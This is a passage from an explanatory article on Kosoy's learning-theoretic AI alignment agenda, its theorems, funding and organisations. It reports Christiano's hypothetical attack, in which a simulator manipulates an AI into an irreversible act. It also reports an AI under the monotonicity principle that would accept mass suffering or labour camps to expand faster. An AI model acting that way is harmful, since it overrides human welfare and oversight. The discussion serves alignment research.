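An agent that uses credal sets still has AIXI's Cartesian privilege, because it describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations. To predict from the laws of physics what its camera will show, it must add "bridge rules" that specify where it is in the universe and how particles translate into pixels. Kosoy and Appel suspect in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that these rules take more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

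They also describe some odd beliefs that result. "All pixels turn black" is a very short description of an observation, so the agent takes seriously the idea that the world will behave quite differently once someone throws a towel over the camera. And because the agent takes its own existence for granted, it cannot favour a theory such as evolution for explaining how agents like it came about.

The most exotic problem is an attack devised by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A superintelligence in some hypothetical universe could simulate our AI's surroundings and give the AI a place in the simulation that is very simple to describe. Because the AI prefers simple hypotheses, it would become almost certain that it was being simulated. The simulator could then induce it to do something irreversible in the real world. Matolcsi thought the argument clever but did not expect anyone to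 build an AI close enough to AIXI for it to apply in this form.

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of programs, including programs whose results the agent does not yet know. It has no bridge rules. An operation called the bridge transform determines which of those programs the universe is running. It is based on the idea that if the universe runs a program, the program's output must affect something physical.

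In the simplest case, one program outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp would be red with probability 0.8 if the output were 0 and with probability 0.3 if it were 1, and otherwise green. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 on red and 0.2 on green, for a total of 0.5, so the transform allows a probability of up to 0.5 that the universe is not running the program. If the lamp were always red for 0 and always green for 1, there would be no overlap, and the universe would certainly be running the program. The agent finds itself in the universe by the same method, checking on which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code.

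If a hypothesis already fixes a program's output, the test always counts the program as running, which seems to make a physical fact depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel raise this problem and suggest as a partial answer that once an agent has learned the output, its memory is a physical record of it.

Under physicalism, the agent's goals also concern which computations the universe runs, so they keep their meaning when the agent replaces a theory of everyday objects with one of quantum fields. For example, an agent that wants diamonds would value computations that simulate a physics in which diamonds are well defined. This approach requires accepting that everything of value is a computation, which many people would dispute. The 2021 article established basic properties of the framework but no regret bounds, and it left open how to handle random physical laws.

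### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can show that the universe is running a program but can never rule it out, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal the program at some smaller scale. Combined with worst-case choice, this leads to the alarming result that running additional computations can never make the world worse by the agent's standards. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

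Suppose the agent values one experience at +1 and a terrible one at −10, and counts a repeated experience only once. An action would create both. The agent judges its options by the worst case, in which the terrible experience is already happening somewhere unseen, so it scores doing nothing at −10 and acting at −9. It therefore takes the action, behaving as if suffering had no negative value. A selfish agent would treat death as the worst possible outcome and always welcome extra copies of itself.

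Kosoy and Appel found this strange and listed four possible responses, starting with the one they thought most plausible:

- Humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory needs an extension for agents like them.
- The formalism may be wrong. One simple repair removes the principle but spoils the way hypotheses behave when the agent adopts a more detailed picture of the world.
- An agent can never be sure that death is really the end, so it may rank death above the worst outcome.
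- People should accept the principle.

They also argued that an AI governed by it might do little harm in practice. The AI would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. In a finite universe, it would also have a reason to prefer good experiences, since every bad one takes up room that a good one could use.

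Matolcsi was not reassured, because such an AI would have no objection to putting the population of Earth in labour camps if that made its expansion into space slightly faster. He therefore considered physicalism a failed framework, and said he would rather face an AI that killed everyone than one that could not conceive of anything worse than non-existence. In April 2023 he also argued that plain infra-Bayesianism leads to the same conclusion if extra copies of an identical experience matter less and less. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes that assumption because it gives hypotheses good mathematical properties, which she conjectured were important for learning.

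Her reply defends the basic theory, since a designer can choose hypotheses that exclude hidden suffering, but physicalism itself needed repair. In her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called the monotonicity principle by far physicalism's biggest problem and reported a proposed solution. Marcus Ogren published a version of physicalism without the principle in April 2025.

### Physicalist Superimitation

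Kosoy's proposal for aligning an AI, which she first called PreDCA, builds on physicalism. The AI would work out what its user wants and pursue it more capably than the user could, for instance because it can run more computations. An ordinary imitator would only copy the user's behaviour.

For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI uses the bridge transform to determine which computations are running. It then identifies the agents among them by scoring how well each program serves some goal, minus a penalty for the goal's complexity. Next it identifies the user by cause and effect. For example, if the AI starts up in a room where one person reads its screen and a camera shows it that person, the two influence each other more quickly and directly than the AI and any other agent do. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no such user or more than one. Otherwise, it infers the user's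 goals. It then chooses the policy that best serves those goals on average across the remaining hypotheses.

The AI looks only at the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. Because it treats the user as a program, it can in principle consider what they would do in situations that never arose.

Kosoy defines an aligned AI as one that maximises the user's utility according to the user's own beliefs, so superimitation would have to get the beliefs right as well as the goals. She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. This would protect the AI against Christiano's attack, because anyone simulating the AI's surroundings convincingly would have to simulate the user too, and the user would have the same reason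 to believe in the simulation.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it is unclear whether it applies to people. If humans are not physicalist agents, the AI must translate their values into physicalist ones, and under the monotonicity principle the AI would ignore their wish to prevent certain experiences. The whole proposal was still informal in 2023, and Kosoy thought the case for a theory of agents was much stronger than the case for using it this way.

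Matolcsi objected to the aim as well as the method. He does not trust any AI that deduces what people want and then maximises it, because an unforeseen discovery about the universe could lead it to do something terrible. He would prefer one that reports the discovery and waits for instructions. Kosoy considers such deference an unnatural concept, hard to define precisely and therefore hard to build. She told him she was not calling for anyone to build a maximising AI on her present assumptions, and that the mathematics was a way to find out whether those assumptions were right.

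## Later theorems, new researchers and later funding

In May 2024, about halfway through the second grant's two-year term, Kosoy completed a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem that supplied some of the results Matolcsi had found missing.

### The thesis on imprecise bandits

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) changes one assumption in the multi-armed bandit problem, one of the simplest problems in learning theory. In this problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees what happens. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed probability distribution of rewards, which the agent doesn't know. Kosoy instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes. In every round, the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution in that arm's set, and an outcome drawn at random from that distribution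 determines the reward. The adversary can base this choice on everything that has happened so far.

In one of her examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. No fixed distribution describes the split, so the standard theory does not apply. The existing theory of adversarial bandits does not help either, because there are infinitely many possible timings and drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light gets slightly longer. Kosoy's learner is given only that the expected total is constant, and must learn its value.

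Let V* be the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees, which is also the value of the game between the agent and the adversary. Over N rounds,

regret = N·V* − expected total reward,

where the adversary plays to make the reward as low as possible. Theorists usually hold a learner in an adversarial problem to a stricter standard, the best single arm in hindsight. Kosoy accepts the weaker one as the price of assuming less about the world.

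Her algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly. If the outcomes stay close to what the hypothesis allows, the agent earns roughly the guaranteed reward, which is at least V*, and so loses little. If they don't, the algorithm cuts the hypotheses that fit badly from the set. Each cut removes at least 13% of the set's volume. After enough cuts, the set is so thin in some direction that the remaining uncertainty in that direction hardly matters, and the argument repeats with one dimension fewer.

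The main theorem limits the regret of this algorithm to

Õ(R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The other symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of rounds.
- D_Z is the dimension of the space in which each hypothesis is a point.
- D_W is the number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the expected outcome.
- C is the difference between the highest and the lowest possible reward.
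- R measures how unevenly those conditions respond to the same change in outcome, across different arms and hypotheses.
- S is the sine of an angle. The conditions define a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, which cuts through the set of all possible outcomes. S is close to 0 if the surface barely grazes the edge of that set. An average outcome can then lie very near the surface and still be far from anything the hypothesis allows, which makes false hypotheses harder to detect.

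In the traffic example only N varies, so regret grows as √N. Going from 100 days to 10,000 multiplies total regret by about ten and cuts regret per day to about a tenth. When the gap between good and bad arms is clear enough, regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

Kosoy also proved lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of her problem, so regret must sometimes grow in proportion to D_Z√N. Two further constructions show that any upper bound of this kind must depend on S and R, though possibly with smaller exponents than in her theorem. She did not know whether it must also depend on D_W. Her theorem is not tight for ordinary linear bandits, where it gives a factor of D_Z² and earlier algorithms achieve D_Z.

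A more serious restriction is that the theorem covers hypotheses that fix an expected value, such as "30% of drivers turn left on average", but not inequalities, such as "at least 30%". Kosoy gives a family of problems with inequalities in which regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension. With D = 21 the exponent is 0.9, close to the linear growth in regret of an agent that learns nothing. This matters because much of what people know about a complicated world takes the form of "at least" or "at most".

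The thesis also does not account for computing time. The agent faces the same arms with the same guarantees in every round, so the problem of traps, or irreversible mistakes, does not arise. Kosoy hoped that later work would extend the framework to reinforcement learning, where actions change the agent's situation.

### Longer episodes and sharper bounds

Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) takes that step for tasks that come in separate episodes. The agent chooses a plan for the whole episode, observes what happens, and starts afresh. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but only a set of possibilities can describe the people in the house, who may react to what the robot did yesterday.

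Appel and Kosoy wanted to know which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which other theorists had developed for ordinary probabilistic models. Given an agent's estimate of how the world behaves, some hypotheses would produce nearly the same observations, to within a distance ε, so the agent can't yet tell them apart from its estimate. The coefficient is the reward the agent might be missing if one of them is true, provided it chooses its actions as well as possible. When hypotheses are sets of distributions, the comparison works in only one direction, because a hypothesis that allows more can produce the same observations as one that allows less, but not the reverse.

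If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can form good enough estimates, its regret over T episodes grows no faster than T raised to a fixed power below 1. No algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. There is still a gap between the upper and lower bounds. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as √ε, regret lies between T^(1/2) and T^(3/4).

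Appel and Kosoy designed an algorithm that forms the estimates the way a prediction market does. Each hypothesis is a gambler who bets against the current estimate, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the gamblers' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The estimate can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis, because that gambler would eventually own more than the total wealth. One extra gambler always bets that rewards will be lower than estimated. Without this gambler, the agent could believe forever that an arm's average reward is 0.9 when it is really 0.8, since both fit a true hypothesis that guarantees only "at least 0.7".

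For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new method reduced the factor D_Z² to D_Z, as in the classical theory. For episodic problems with a finite number of states and actions, the best earlier bound on the loss over T episodes grew as T^(2/3), while theirs grows as T^(1/2). Ignoring the other factors, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000 over a million episodes. They also point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, since each describes only part of the world, and that the agent will do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. This is close to the original aim of infra-Bayesianism. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and the setting still excludes permanent traps because the agent starts afresh after every episode.

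Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies prediction alone, without rewards or probabilities. For each case, the learner predicts a set of possible labels. The prediction is correct if the set includes the actual label and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, a program that compresses Python code should learn that "2=" can only be followed by another "=", while "2==" may be followed by many symbols. Predicting every symbol each time would always include the actual one but would be useless, so it counts as a mistake whenever the true hypothesis rules out any symbol.

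In the classical theory, the number of mistakes in N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that this setting adds exactly one more possibility, growth of about √N. In her example, the label is always 1 for one secret number and either 0 or 1 for every other number. An opponent with 10,000 rounds can show each of 100 numbers up to 100 times, always with the label 1, until the learner commits to "only 1". The opponent then shows a 0 and moves to the next number. A learner that commits every time makes 100 mistakes, one per number. If it never commits on some number, that number may be the secret one, in which case its 100 cautious answers were all mistakes.

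The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is in the learner's class. Kosoy reported that early attempts to drop this assumption suggested the classical methods would not work.

### Computing time, and a theorem improved by AI

The thesis and the 2025 paper with Appel show how much an agent can learn from limited experience, but a real machine also has limited time to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case of robust bandits, which the thesis called imprecise bandits, that an algorithm can learn in polynomial time. This means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In this case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary Euclidean space, and the reward is linear.

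Their first algorithm plays an arm for a fixed block of about T^(2/3) rounds before checking whether to switch, and its regret also grows as T^(2/3). The second checks after every round and drops an arm as soon as the evidence against its current hypothesis is strong enough. This reduces the regret to about √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Finite lists are a natural case that the thesis treats at length, so the fast algorithm doesn't cover much of what one would want to use it for. In the simplex case, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning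 is still hard. Turning the theory into practical algorithms will therefore require additional assumptions, and nobody yet knows which ones are both sufficient and realistic.

The work grew out of several months of brainstorming with OpenAI's models. Kosoy and Pathak chose the question and the definitions, and proved the hardness results and the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, using the models to find relevant literature. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which strengthened the main theorem by improving the bound to √T. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix from their notes. Kosoy and Pathak do not discuss what this means for the rest of the agenda, but it suggests that a shortage of mathematicians' time is becoming less of an obstacle once somebody has defined the problem well.

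### Who paid for these papers

None of the four works lists the LTFF as a funder. Three list Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the charity through which EA Funds legally operated in the United States, probably in reference to the LTFF's grant.

| Work | Funders acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Kosoy's thesis, 2024 | MIRI, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, Hebrew University scholarship |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | MIRI, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, ARIA, Survival and Flourishing Corporation |
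| Kosoy on ambiguous learning, 2025 | The same four |
| Kosoy and Pathak, 2026 | ARIA, Coefficient Giving |

ARIA is the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Coefficient Giving is the large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. MIRI's absence from the 2026 paper is consistent with a stipend that ran out in 2025, but MIRI may still have supported Kosoy in other ways.

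The paper by Appel and Kosoy passed peer review and appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue in the field. Kosoy released the paper with Pathak and the work on ambiguous learning as preprints.

There are early signs that the theory is being used for more than proofs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that plan with infra-Bayesian beliefs in small, finite settings, including the extra constant that distinguishes these beliefs from plain credal sets. Such agents are designed to do better in the worst case, so the result shows that the theory can run on a computer more than it tests whether the theory is the right one.

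### Teaching the agenda

In 2023 Habryka could not find anyone to explain Kosoy's work to him. Since then she has put a lot of effort into teaching it. She mentored students in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, and recorded her lectures for the winter 2024 group. Her spouse, Marcus Ogren, who wrote the 2025 revision of physicalism, edited the recordings for YouTube. Her students typically take an idea that has only been sketched, write it up more clearly or rigorously, and sometimes prove the first basic results. Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint organised a separate recorded course on statistical learning theory, the mathematics that newcomers need first.

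Two newcomers also received small grants. The LTFF gave $4,400 to Viktoria Malyasova, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group and funder concerned with future suffering, gave £9,600 to Lukas Holter Melgaard.

In February 2025, Kosoy proposed her own three-month summer programme in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*. She planned to take two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science, pay them a stipend, and bring them together for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Applicants would have had to solve a set of mathematical problems. She called the agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical alignment problem and said people could pursue many of its research directions in parallel.

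She soon reported that interest was modest, and later cancelled the programme for lack of funding. Pathak did respond, but wanted to see the list of projects before deciding whether to apply. He later questioned one of the main arguments for infra-Bayesianism, and by October 2026 he was Kosoy's co-author. Because the agenda is so technical, it may gain more from one sceptical learning theorist like him than from a larger group of beginners.

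Kosoy became a mentor for summer 2026 at PIBBSS, an AI safety fellowship programme, and referred people there if they still wanted her as a mentor. She told applicants that exceptional fellows might later get a paid research position with her if there was money for it.

### ALTER and CORAL

Two organisations have tried to turn the agenda from one person's project into a group's. The first, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), is an Israeli charity directed by David Manheim, with Kosoy on its board. In *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning theoretic AI*, Kosoy advertised a research post there, to be funded by the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. ALTER received $320,000 from the Future Fund and returned most of it, according to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*.

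The same page lists $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants specifically for learning-theoretic AI research, more than one and a half times the LTFF's two grants to Kosoy combined. EA Funds also gave ALTER more than $150,000, though not necessarily for this research.

ALTER offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 2023, with the possibility of a job for the winner. It is unclear whether anyone won.

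The second organisation is the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which Appel and Kosoy named as an affiliation in 2025. Kosoy also had a post in the mathematics faculty of the Technion, a university in Haifa. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund to pay for a third CORAL researcher, but raised nothing. Pathak had nonetheless joined by October 2026, and ARIA and Coefficient Giving, both larger funders than the LTFF, funded the group's latest paper. But the failed appeal and the cancelled summer programme suggest that money for more people remained hard to find.

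### The end of the LTFF

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had paid Kosoy as an individual, closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by one of the managers in a personal capacity, explains that few others made grants for AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but by 2026 several funders ran large programmes. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. The grants the writer found most exciting, including some to individuals, often created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund.

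The writer also doubted that full-time grantmakers could develop deep views of a field, since they spend so little time on technical work. The LTFF had therefore relied mostly on managers with other jobs in the field, but Habryka still depended on referees in Kosoy's case.

The managers decided to give a quarter of the remaining money, about $3.7 million in total, to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor at EA Funds led by Lowe Lundin. That fund accepts applications at any time and can make small grants to individuals. The managers kept control of the rest, for existing applicants and for projects in the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators rank projects and funders choose which evaluators to follow.

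They did not pass on the LTFF's name, because the writer thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. One of them was Habryka, who founded Lightcone Commons and planned to take part in its first round.
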